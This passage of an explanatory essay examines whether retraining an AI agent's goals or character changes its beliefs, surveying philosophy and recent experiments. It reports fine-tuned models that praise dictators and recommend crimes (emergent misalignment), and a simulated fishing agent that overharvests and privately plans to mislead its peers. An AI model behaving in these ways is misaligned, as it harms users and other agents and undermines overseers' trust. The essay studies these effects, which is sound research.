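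No real agent has enough computing power to calculate exact probabilities and expected utilities in a complicated world, so weak agents will fall far short of that ideal. If incoherence is a disadvantage, stronger agents will come closer to it, and the sort of preferences an agent has will depend partly on its intelligence. But this affects the form of the preferences more than their content. An agent that maximises paperclips is no less coherent than one that maximises staples, so a pressure towards coherence favours neither. Thornley's agents with gaps in their preferences also show that an agent can avoid exploitation without fully reaching the ideal.

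Another premise is that careful reasoning can change an agent's views even on questions it will never settle. The model for this is logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved by running a market in which many programs bet on them. If no proof could ever settle a statement, its probability may end up anywhere, as if it were a matter of taste, but it still changes as the market makes it consistent with everything else. An agent that reasoned about what is valuable in this way would keep changing its values without approaching one correct answer. Critics reply that when an unprovable statement bears on a goal, the difficulty is part of the goal itself, which the strong orthogonality thesis already allows for. This reply seems right when the goal is clear and the facts are hard to establish, but it helps less when the agent is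 unsure what its goal means.

Learning can easily change an agent's goals, because goals depend on the agent's concepts for what exists, known as its ontology, and learning changes those concepts. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips starts with a parts catalogue in which every item either is a paperclip or isn't. Later it comes to describe the factory in terms of atoms. The laws of physics don't determine how far a wire must bend to be a paperclip, so the agent has to decide whether half-finished clips count. Different translations of the old goal into the new concepts would give the agent different goals, and there is no generally accepted method for choosing among them.

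Failure to find a method so far is only weak evidence that none exists. A defender of orthogonality can also say that the agent would reinterpret its goal as faithfully as it could, just as people went on wanting water after chemists discovered what it was made of. This reply works when the new concept picks out nearly the same things as the old one. It is less clear how an agent should reinterpret a wish to survive once it learns that it can run as several copies at once.

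The thesis also draws on attempts to design agents with separate beliefs and goals. In some theoretical designs, the agent predicts by searching through a huge number of programs. The search may find a program that has its own goals and skews its predictions to serve them. Researchers call such programs optimisation daemons. One answer is that a sufficiently intelligent agent could build something like an immune system against them. So far both the threat and the defence are largely theoretical.

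Human cases are better documented. A woman might think that she would not survive having her atoms replaced, then learn that atoms of the same kind are physically identical and stop minding the replacement. If only her belief changed, and she valued the same thing throughout, such as her own continued existence, that value has to be vague enough to fit her attitudes both before and after. It is then hard to say what the value was. Different combinations of belief and desire can also explain the same behaviour, which makes it harder for an observer to tell which of them changed.

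If Taylor is right, retraining the paperclip agent will probably disturb some of its beliefs along with its goal, most likely those that helped define the goal. Her arguments don't establish how many. They are mainly about what happens to values as intelligence grows, whereas the company wants to change the agent's values and keep its intelligence fixed. Even if an agent's values and beliefs became entangled as they developed, it might still be possible to edit the values fairly precisely.

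### What competition would favour

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor by proposing a direction in which goals will move. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues that training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce one. An agent with so narrow a goal would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact every time its understanding changed radically, and defend the goal even after discovering that it was an accident of training. Rivals that valued intelligence and power directly would not have to do either, and the essay expects them to win.

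Critics answered that the orthogonality thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which goals competition favours. On that reading, the essay argues against a claim that few people hold, although the essay is still relevant to forecasts of what AI companies will produce. Another reply is that knowing where a goal came from need not weaken it. For example, people know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they still love them.

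The essay's author admits that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and resources as means to its goal, so the case depends largely on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep the narrow goal, which the author doesn't estimate. The author thinks the most serious difficulty is that one agent might win early and freeze its goal in place, but expects even that agent to need ever more intelligence to stay in control. A commenter notes that ants do very well without much intelligence. The author lists results that would count against the argument, including increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns which goals last in a population of competing agents and gives little indication of what the paperclip agent will believe the week after its retraining.

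### The price of a goal that can be swapped

A more practical objection concerns efficiency. The fruit program is easy to redirect because it keeps its table, its reward and its planning procedure apart. Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes being able to build an agent with any goal from being able to switch one agent's goal while it is running, and argues that the second ability reduces efficiency. Planning every action from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so many AI systems learn directly which actions earn reward. A version of the fruit program trained this way might have learned only "go east". When the engineer starts rewarding pears, the program has no table to consult and must learn again.

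Training on one reward can also narrow the world model. An agent that has only earned points for apples may learn nothing about pears, and changing its reward cannot supply that missing knowledge. Millidge concludes that real systems will fall between the two extremes, depending on how many different tasks they have to do. A commenter adds that large models trained on broad data have limited flexibility, in that they can pursue any goal that is plausible under that data. For example, a language model has already read about apples, pears, paperclips and staples before anyone gives it an instruction.

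An agent's goals can affect which facts it learns. Suppose that learning any fact takes an agent 1 unit of effort. Knowing which path leads to the apple trees is worth 3 units to an apple-seeker and nothing to a pear-seeker, and the reverse is true of the path to the pear trees. The apple-seeker gains 2 units by learning the apple path and would lose 1 by learning the pear path, so it learns only the apple path. For the same reason, the pear-seeker learns only the pear path.

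The two agents end up with different maps of the same orchard, although both reason well and neither has made a mistake. The maps don't contradict each other, and combining them would produce a better map than either agent has.

Now suppose the engineer turns the apple-seeker into a pear-seeker after it has learned A. At first its map stays the same, as in the fruit program. But B is now worth 3 to it, so it learns B too and ends up knowing both paths. An agent that had always wanted pears would know only B. The change of goal did affect the agent's beliefs, but only later, by changing what it chose to investigate, and the agent still knows A because of its old goal.

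The difference between the maps depends on how much effort learning takes. If it took none, both agents might as well learn everything, and if each fact took 4 units of effort, neither agent would learn either fact. Facts that help with almost any goal, such as how to open the orchard gate, would appear on both maps. A language model has already learned most of its general knowledge during pretraining, so we should expect a new goal to make more difference to what the model finds out while working as an agent than to what it already knows.

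### Four things a changed worldview could mean

Someone who says retraining changed the paperclip agent's view of the world could mean any of four changes, each of which needs a different explanation.

After its goal changes, the agent might contradict what it used to believe, for example by saying that the supplier delivers on Tuesdays when it used to say Thursdays. The orchard example gives no reason to expect this, because a wrong delivery day is as bad for making staples as for making paperclips. It could still happen if the retraining accidentally damaged what the agent knew, or if a false belief helped the agent achieve its new goal, as when a salesman sells more because he sincerely overrates his product.

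The agent's beliefs might instead cover different subjects. For example, it might learn about staple guns and stop keeping up with the price of paperclip wire. This happened in the orchard and is the least alarming of the four possibilities, since any specialist's knowledge has similar gaps.

A third possibility is a different general outlook, such as a belief that most suppliers are unreliable, which can arise when agents read different evidence. Suppose that 10% of deliveries arrive late. An agent that orders materials reads every delivery record and learns this. An agent whose goal is to obtain refunds reads only the complaints and may conclude that lateness is normal, even though every complaint is true. A careful reasoner would allow for complaints not being a fair sample, so the difference in outlook requires both a goal that directs attention and a failure to correct for it.

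Finally, the agent might see itself differently, and some of its beliefs about itself must change if they are to stay accurate. If it believed "I want to make paperclips", that belief became false when the company retrained it, as did its prediction that it would be bending wire into clips on Friday. Even the fruit program would need a correction if its table included a row for where it would be at noon. So an agent with an accurate model of its own goals can't change them and keep every belief the same without that model becoming inaccurate. The correction could be tiny, or it could spread to other beliefs if the agent infers what kind of agent it must be from what it now does. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do this.

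The first two changes concern particular facts. Only the last two affect a worldview, meaning general beliefs about the world, people and oneself. An agent could pass every factual test after retraining and still have a new worldview.

### Desires that are also beliefs

All of this assumes that wanting and believing are different, even if they are hard to separate in practice. Philosophers who believe in besires, single states that both describe the world and move an agent to act, reject this assumption in some cases, usually moral ones. They argue that a kind person who sees that a stranger needs help does not need a separate desire to help, because seeing the need already involves being moved by it.

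Humeans answer that a depressed man may still believe he ought to visit his mother but lose all desire to do it. If the desire can disappear while the belief remains, they were never a single state. Defenders of besires, states that are both belief and desire, can say that he no longer sees the visit in quite the same way, so his belief has changed too. That is difficult to test, since he would say the same things about the visit as before.

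The philosopher David Lewis gave the most precise argument on the Humean side in *Desire as Belief* (1988), which Bostrom cites as a defence of Hume's view. Lewis argued against the idea that the strength of an agent's desire for something always equals the probability it assigns to that thing being good. To see the problem, let A be the proposition that the agent gets an apple, and let G be the proposition that its getting an apple is good. The agent gives each a probability of 1/2 and regards them as independent. The theory therefore implies that its desire for A should have a strength of 1/2.

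A reliable source now tells the agent that at least one of A and G is true. The agent had given that a probability of 3/4, so the probability of G rises to

P(G | A or G) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

However, the desire should not change. In the decision theory that Lewis used, how much an agent wants A depends on what it expects the world to be like if A is true. If A is true, "at least one of A and G" must also be true, so learning this does not change what the agent expects given A. The desire stays at 1/2 while the belief rises to 2/3, so the two cannot always be equal.

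The philosopher Huw Price replied that the desire should match the probability that getting an apple is good given that the agent gets one. That probability is 1/2 both before and after the news, so this case doesn't refute his version. Other critics reject the rule that kept the desire fixed, which is part of one version of decision theory but not of its main rival. Lewis's result therefore rules out one exact equation between desire and belief, but not every close connection.

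Even if besires exist, they would make only some beliefs hard to keep when an agent's goals change. An engineer who removed the agent's desire for apples might also have to remove its belief that apples are good, but its belief that the apples are to the east would be unaffected.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also blurs the distinction between goals and beliefs. It says that an agent acts to make its observations match its expectations. For example, a person's body "expects" a temperature of about 37°C, and shivering raises its temperature to match. The theory models an agent that seeks apples as strongly expecting to find them, instead of assigning a reward to apples.

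In the usual mathematical version, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

E[ln P(o)] + expected information gain,

where o is what the agent will observe and P(o) is the probability that its preferences assign to that observation. Suppose it "expects" an apple with a probability of 0.9 and a pear with a probability of 0.1. Leaving information aside, an action that is certain to produce an apple scores ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and one that is certain to produce a pear scores ln 0.1, or about −2.30. The agent goes for the apple. To make it seek pears, an engineer would exchange the two probabilities, so that changing its goal would mean changing something the theory treats as a belief.

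The obvious reply is that only the label has changed. When the agent finds a pear, it doesn't conclude that apples are rarer than it thought. It keeps looking for an apple, as an agent with an unmet desire would. Standard models also store the preferred observations separately from the agent's expectations about what causes what, so the engineer can swap the two numbers and leave the rest alone, as with the fruit program.

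The theory changes the orchard example because the score includes a bonus for information, whether or not the information leads to apples. An active inference agent might make an effort to learn where the pears are, so its map would depend less on its goal. But the separation is weaker in models that learn their preferences from what they usually observe. If an apple-seeker of that kind spent long enough among pear trees, it would come to expect pears and so to want them.

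## What changing a language model's goals or character does to its beliefs

The company could change the paperclip agent in four ways, from shallowest to deepest: edit the prompt, let a long conversation build up, fine-tune the weights on a few thousand examples, or put the underlying model through all of post-training again. Researchers have made each kind of change and then questioned the models about the world, people or themselves. They mostly measured general outlook and self-image, and sometimes tested particular facts.

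These studies usually changed a model's role, character or beliefs. None changed its goal alone, so their results are only indirect evidence of how switching a model's goal from paperclips to staples would affect its beliefs.

### Prompts

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any effect it has on the model's beliefs should end when the prompt is removed. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave two surveys to eight models from six companies. The first, the Primals Inventory, has 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (animate and full of intention). Each scale is scored from 0 to 5, and 5,171 adults had already responded to the same statements. The second has 42 questions covering 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, authority and the source of morality. The researchers asked each question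 in a fresh session and repeated both surveys ten times.

They then used a single sentence to give the models one of four roles: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The first two roles had no effect on ratings on the four basic scales, and the two tax roles had small effects. The tax-evader role lowered the ratings for good and safe but raised the rating for alive. The roles had a larger effect on answers to the wider survey. The philosopher leaned towards a spiritual account of reality, the tax accountant leaned towards hierarchy, and the tax evader changed more positions than any other role.

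Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the basic scales measure something like a stable disposition, while the wider survey is more sensitive to the role. The difference may also come partly from the format. The wider survey makes a model choose between positions, so a slight change in its leaning can flip an answer, whereas the same change would barely move a scale that averages several ratings. Even with no system prompt, a model's answers to about 13% of the wider survey's questions changed from one run to the next.

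The two tax roles share an occupation but have different aims, so comparing them comes close to testing a change of goal alone. The tax-evader role changed more of the models' positions than the honest-accountant role did, especially on moral and social questions. But an accountant who helps clients cheat presumably also has a different character, and the survey can't separate the effect of character from that of the goal. The models also may not have fully adopted the evader role. With that prompt they refused many more harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, which suggests that some were reacting to a suspicious instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the role.

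A longer prompt that assigned no role had a broader effect. It described four contemplative principles, including mindfulness and boundless care, and changed more than half of the positions on the wider survey. The largest changes matched the prompt's content, so the models may have been repeating it.

### Conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between opposing statements before and after a long task. In one task, two models from different families debated for ten rounds. In another, one model tried to persuade a second that had no side to defend. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about safety. In two further tasks, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did their own research online, then answered 51 political questions. The table gives the percentage of cases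 in which a model's stated belief changed. The persuasion column covers only persuaders that relied on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

GPT-5's 54.7% shift was in its judgements about what one ought to do, so it doesn't show that the model's factual beliefs changed. Random variation probably explains little of the shift, at least if GPT-5 answers moral questions about as consistently as political ones, because its political answers changed only 1.7% of the time after research.

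Each debater was trying to win the other over, and that goal might have influenced what it came to believe. The persuasion task is a useful comparison because the target had no such goal. GPT-5 changed its answers more often in that task than in the debate, so for that model, at least, hearing arguments was enough to change its answers without a goal of winning anyone over.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. Claude Sonnet 4's choice of action changed in 40.0% of cases after a debate, but its stated belief changed in only 24.9%. In longer persuasion sessions, stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation continued, so asking only for the model's opinion would have missed part of the change.

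A model's beliefs can change even when nobody argues for anything. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages with no task or set topic. Afterwards, the six models they surveyed rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive. The models also moved towards moral relativism and away from mechanical explanations of nature. Some settled into the spiritual and meditative language that Anthropic had previously reported in conversations between copies of Claude. The opening prompt accounts for some of the rise in the ratings, but the full conversation changed more positions than the prompt alone.

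The paperclip agent might spend six weeks corresponding with suppliers before the company retrains it. If its views then differ from those it held at the start, the correspondence could be the cause just as easily as the retraining. To tell the two effects apart, the company would have to clear the accumulated text before asking the agent for its views.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and its effects can extend well beyond the training examples. The best-known case is from 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Such answers made up 20% of its responses to eight selected questions and 6% of its responses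 to a broader set of 48. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, mostly disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

The training changed a behaviour, and the questions mostly revealed attitudes and character. A model that praises a dictator has expressed admiration, but we can't tell from that whether its beliefs about history have changed.

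Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, which did change a model's answer about a particular fact. After learning to use archaic names for birds, the model stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did between 1876 and 1889. The old bird names don't contradict the fact that there are now 50. The model might have lost its knowledge of the other twelve states, but it seems more likely that it was answering as someone who lived before they joined. Asking the model to answer as a present-day geographer would help settle which explanation is right.

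### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues explain both results with their persona selection model. They propose that rewarding a certain reply in training makes the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that reply in that situation. A character has beliefs as well as habits, so a model that learns the habits may also acquire the beliefs, even if those beliefs never appear in the training examples.

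This resembles updating on evidence, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly it could happen. Suppose the model's initial probabilities are 99% that the Assistant is honest and 1% that it is malicious. An honest programmer puts a security hole into code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such code,

P(malicious | insecure code) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 34%.

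After a second example, the probability is about 96%. But if the user asks for insecure code and both characters would supply it equally often, the examples are no evidence either way and the probability stays at 1%. Developers use this in inoculation prompting. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues find the comparison useful but think that treating fine-tuning as nothing more than this kind of updating is somewhat too strong.

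If they are right, how much a new goal changes an agent's beliefs depends on what the goal suggests about the agent. A character who fills orders for staples is much like one who fills orders for paperclips, so switching from one to the other should barely change the agent's beliefs. Retraining the agent to send customers underfilled boxes could change them much more, because people who cheat customers tend to hold different views about customers.

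Models' internal activity provides evidence for the persona selection model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared this activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates it into recognisable components called features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls the misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's earlier behaviour, which is easier to explain if the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment had selected a different character than if it had rebuilt the model's values.

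In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open-weight models by searching a million web documents for text that activated them. They kept finding stories about villains and domination. Amplifying single features made otherwise well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Both studies show that representations of character influence what models do, but neither tests whether a model that plays a villain also adopts a villain's beliefs about how the world works.

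### Rival explanations

Emergent misalignment might instead be a side effect of training. Some of the weight changes that help a model write insecure code may also affect unrelated behaviour, without any inference about character. Nadaf tested this explanation against the idea that the model infers what kind of author it is imitating. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subject areas, before any harmful fine-tuning.

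When Nadaf blocked that pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the first pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the side-effect account predicts. That fits the inference account, since someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to have a bad character than someone who gives bad advice about only one of them.

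Other results from the same experiments fit less well. The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may be why it didn't become misaligned. Nadaf also compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. Contrary to expectation, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned free answers more often (4.5% to 8.0% of the time) than those trained on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). The intent behind the code slightly changed the first step of training in the expected direction, but this difference didn't appear in what the models later wrote.

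In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to portray characters. If training only made the Assistant's character worse, the model should still portray other characters as well as before. They had models from four families play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality ten times as each person. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Much of that loss of consistency also occurred with harmless training, which suggests that fine-tuning itself is partly the cause.

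This finding makes any survey taken after fine-tuning harder to interpret. If a model rates the dishonesty of strangers at 3 before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards, it may have become more cynical, or it may have lost the ability to give a moderate answer.

The new character also seems less unified than one might expect from the persona selection model. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. They showed the resulting models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which they resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the model trained on bad security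 advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 97% of the test questions, and the model trained on bad legal advice did so on 92%.

These models' behaviour had changed, but their descriptions of themselves had not changed to match. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely answer only 14% of the time. Preliminary measurements of internal activity suggest that the networks encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately.

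If persona selection allows a harmful character to think either well or badly of itself, it doesn't predict which self-image a given kind of training will produce. This weakens two replies that supporters could make, though both are true of people: a malicious character would lie about being malicious, and plenty of people who do harm think well of themselves.

### Training a belief about oneself

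Researchers studying emergent misalignment changed models' behaviour and looked for effects on their outlook. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to change a model's belief about itself directly. Cognitive behavioural therapists often assume that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", influences how a person explains events, what they notice and whether they try. The researchers wanted to know if a language model would generalise in the same way.

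Researchers trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions that reflected one of six beliefs about the self, such as being capable or being incapable. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then tested the models on new situations, including questions on topics the training hadn't covered, such as coping, memory and the causes of events. Models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the average was 16.7%.

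The training prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Wu and colleagues repeated the test without that prompt, and again with a standard helpful-assistant prompt. Between 44% and 88% of the shift remained, so the belief was not limited to the role in which the model learned it.

The training affected behaviour too. Models trained to think themselves incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to think themselves capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. When the researchers removed that option, both got about the same number right, so the models trained to think themselves incapable still had the knowledge but were less ready to use it.

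On a separate test of factual accuracy, versions with negative and positive beliefs differed by at most 2.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In Qwen3-8B, versions with negative beliefs scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower. These figures compare the trained versions with each other, so they don't show how much accuracy either lost relative to the original model.

The models' judgements about other people shifted by similar amounts, including those about somebody who never appeared in the training text. So, like the models that had learned to claim consciousness, these models had learned something broader than a description of themselves. But at most 0.1% of their answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, so they hadn't become generally malicious.

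It is doubtful whether "belief" is the right word. When the researchers corrected for how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to give each reply regardless of the situation, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others. A person who feels incapable usually feels it more in an exam than at a bus stop, whereas these models seem to have become more inclined to say certain things in any situation.

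### Training beliefs about other people

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, held the situation constant and changed what models had read about the people who use AI. They wrote four sets of news articles, research papers and other documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in one set, exploit others in another, pursue legitimate ambitions in a third, and just finish a task in the fourth. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

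The copies believed the documents they were trained on, and the training also changed their general outlook. On scales like those in the Primals Inventory, training on documents about exploitative users lowered their ratings of the world as good and safe, while training on documents about helpful users raised them. Even when documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' account 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text.

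The new beliefs changed how the models acted on the same information. In a trust game, each model could send up to $10 to a partner, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which the partner had returned very little, the model with the darker view of users sent 8 cents to a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. The model trained on helpful users sent more to the person (about $4.30) but less to the device (about $5.40). The models therefore differed mainly in how much they distrusted people. Kumar and colleagues found some of the same effects in a second model, OLMo, but not this reversal between person and device.

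Their fishing simulation is almost the reverse of the staples case, because the instructions stayed the same and the beliefs differed. Five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and each was told to maximise its own long-run income. The remaining stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so the lake could last indefinitely if each agent took 10 tons a month. All the groups of five untrained agents lasted the full year. When one member had learned that users are exploitative, it took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and none of the 15 groups lasted the year. In every run, that agent also privately planned to mislead the others.

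A difference in belief could explain the catch without any difference in goals, because an agent that expects everyone else to cheat has some reason to grab the fish first. It explains the planned deception less easily. This training also raised the model's scores for manipulative and callous traits, and made it more willing to help users with malicious requests. Changing the model's beliefs about other people seems to have changed its character too.

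The persona selection model can accommodate this if a character fits the world it lives in, but these documents were about users, not the Assistant. Kumar and colleagues also limited how far the models could move from the usual Assistant persona along a direction of internal activity that earlier researchers had identified. The beliefs about users remained, and the amounts sent in the trust game hardly changed. When the researchers trained a model on stories about misbehaving AI, it endorsed the dark account of users only 7.8% of the time. At least some of a model's outlook therefore seems to change through something other than a shift in the Assistant's character, or at least in the part of that character the direction captures.

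### Full post-training

Post-training changes more than any of these experiments did. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the Primals Inventory to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and to the Instruct version that Meta made from it. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The Instruct version scored significantly lower on good, safe and alive, and about the same on enticing.

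They suggest that training a model to be harmless may teach it to expect harm. The experiment with exploitative users gives this some indirect support, because a model that learned to expect misuse came to see the world as less good and less safe. But Meta's post-training combined several methods, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. The base model has no chat format, so the researchers had to present the questions to it as a plain transcript.

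The base model may not have had a worldview to lose. A base model continues a survey as some human writer might, so we would expect it to get human-like scores even if it had no settled opinions of its own. Post-training may have replaced many different imagined respondents with a single, rather gloomy Assistant. That would be a change of character in the persona selection sense, and the result does not imply that the model's goals changed.

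Marks and colleagues report a more direct sign that preferences affect predictions. They wrote messages in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked, such as a probability puzzle, or one it disliked, such as working out how to poison a city's water. They then had the model continue the user's message. In one case, it gave an 88% probability to the side with the puzzle and 1% to the other. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the message. The base model usually put the probability near 50%.

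If those probabilities express what the model expects, post-training produced wishful thinking along with the preferences. The model might instead be avoiding text that leads towards a harmful request. Marks and colleagues note that post-trained models resist writing some dangerous material even outside a conversation, and a habit of avoiding such text would produce the same probabilities without any false belief about coins.

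People also reason towards conclusions that suit them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could encourage this in a model that writes out its reasoning. If the reward depends only on the conclusion, the model can earn it with a bad argument as well as a good one. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment in reasoning models, but this doesn't show that the models engaged in motivated reasoning. Migliarini and colleagues found something closer to it, because changing the models' role altered how they judged the same evidence about a replacement. Their experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

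### Whether facts survive

Much of this evidence fits the idea that a model's outlook can change while its factual knowledge stays the same. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, training on insecure code reduced GPT-4.1's alignment score from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100. They also gave all four model families 228 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and found no statistically detectable loss of accuracy in any of them. Accuracy fell by about 2.3 percentage points in GPT-4o and Qwen3, but drops of that size could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues likewise report that models with very different views of humanity perform broadly similarly on benchmarks.

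However, a general-knowledge test like MMLU could easily miss the beliefs that matter to an agent at work, such as which supplier delivers on Thursdays. Training on something unrelated can also change a plain factual answer if it brings out a character who would have got the answer wrong, as happened with the model that counted 38 states.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss a model's tendency to decline questions it could answer. The "incapable" models did as well as the confident ones when they had to pick an answer, but much worse when they could decline to give one. If retraining had the same effect on the paperclip agent, the company could give it a multiple-choice test on delivery days, find its knowledge intact, and put it back to work. The agent would then tell a customer that it didn't know when the wire was coming.

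## Whether language models have motivational depth

An agent may tell a customer it doesn't know when a wire transfer will arrive, even though it could look up the date. It may believe it can't look it up, or it may not care much whether the customer finds out. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the agent wants anything and how deep its wants go. Under the working definition of motivational depth, wants are deeper the more they persist across contexts, direct the agent's effort, trade off against one another and explain one another.

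### What depth requires

A want persists if it survives changes that have nothing to do with its object. Losing the desire for lunch after eating it is not evidence that the desire was shallow. But suppose the paperclip agent ranks helping customers above saving money, then reverses the ranking when an operator asks for the answer in a spreadsheet. The format has no bearing on customers or money, so the original ranking was weak evidence of what the agent wants.

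An agent that wants something normally also works to get it, if it can do anything that would help. A woman may hope for sun in Lisbon, where her cousin is on holiday, and do nothing about it because she can't affect the weather. A fair test of effort therefore has to give the agent a way to get what it prefers, and the agent has to understand that working harder makes success more likely.

Consistent trade-offs are the easiest part of the definition to measure, and most research on models' utilities has concentrated on them. But an agent can make consistent trade-offs in its stated choices without ever acting to get what it chose.

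One want explains another when an agent has the second because of the first. The paperclip agent, for example, might want wire only because it wants to make paperclips. A ranking of outcomes can be perfectly consistent and still lack this structure. If a model ranks saving a panda above saving a cockroach, we can't tell from the ranking whether it cares about rare animals or has just read a lot of affectionate writing about pandas.

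Harry Frankfurt distinguished having a desire from wanting that desire to be the one that moves you to act. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Another addict might have the same craving and not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called creatures like this "wantons" and counted animals and very young children among them. Since he thought wantons have desires, a model that neither endorsed nor rejected its desires could still have them. Endorsement is better understood as a further kind of motivational depth than as a condition for having desires.

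### A chess engine, a bee, an actor and a chatbot

A chess engine does well on most of these criteria within chess. It gives up a pawn for a better position at the same rate in every game, and many engines use more time on difficult positions. Its moves can even be explained in terms of one another, since it attacks a knight in order to win it and wins the knight in order to reach checkmate. But it pursues nothing outside chess and has no view about whether winning is worthwhile.

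A foraging bee is almost the opposite. It looks for nectar in any garden it reaches, flies farther when the nearby flowers are empty, and passes over poor flowers for richer ones. But there is less evidence that it wants one thing because it wants another. Hunger could set off the flying and then the searching, without the bee wanting to reach the garden because it wants nectar.

A method actor playing Macbeth may feel some of the character's wants on stage. Those wants are richly connected. For example, Macbeth wants Banquo dead in order to keep the crown from Banquo's descendants. But if the theatre catches fire, the actor will forget about Banquo and run for the door. The wants that persist are the actor's own, and they include giving a good performance. An audience that saw only the play would learn a lot about what Macbeth wants but hardly anything about the actor.

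A chatbot planning somebody's holiday can weigh a sea view against the price of the room and give a reason for each choice. But the user supplied the aim, and the conversation may end before the chatbot meets an obstacle. We can check whether anything ever interrupts the chatbot's role, as the fire interrupted the actor's. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to play an accountant who helps clients evade taxes, that may have been such an interruption, but it could equally have been a trained reaction to a suspicious prompt.

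### Whose wants they might be

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models represent the world internally but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They present much of the case that models have no wants of their own. An agent's goals come from a user's prompt, each session typically starts with no memory of the last, and a small change in wording can change what the model does. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the system prompt and the user all influence its behaviour at once, and no clear hierarchy of goals determines which prevails. A sceptic can add that the first word of a chatbot's reply often determines whether it refuses a request. This leaves little room for the weighing and second thoughts that go into a human decision, although models that reason before answering have more.

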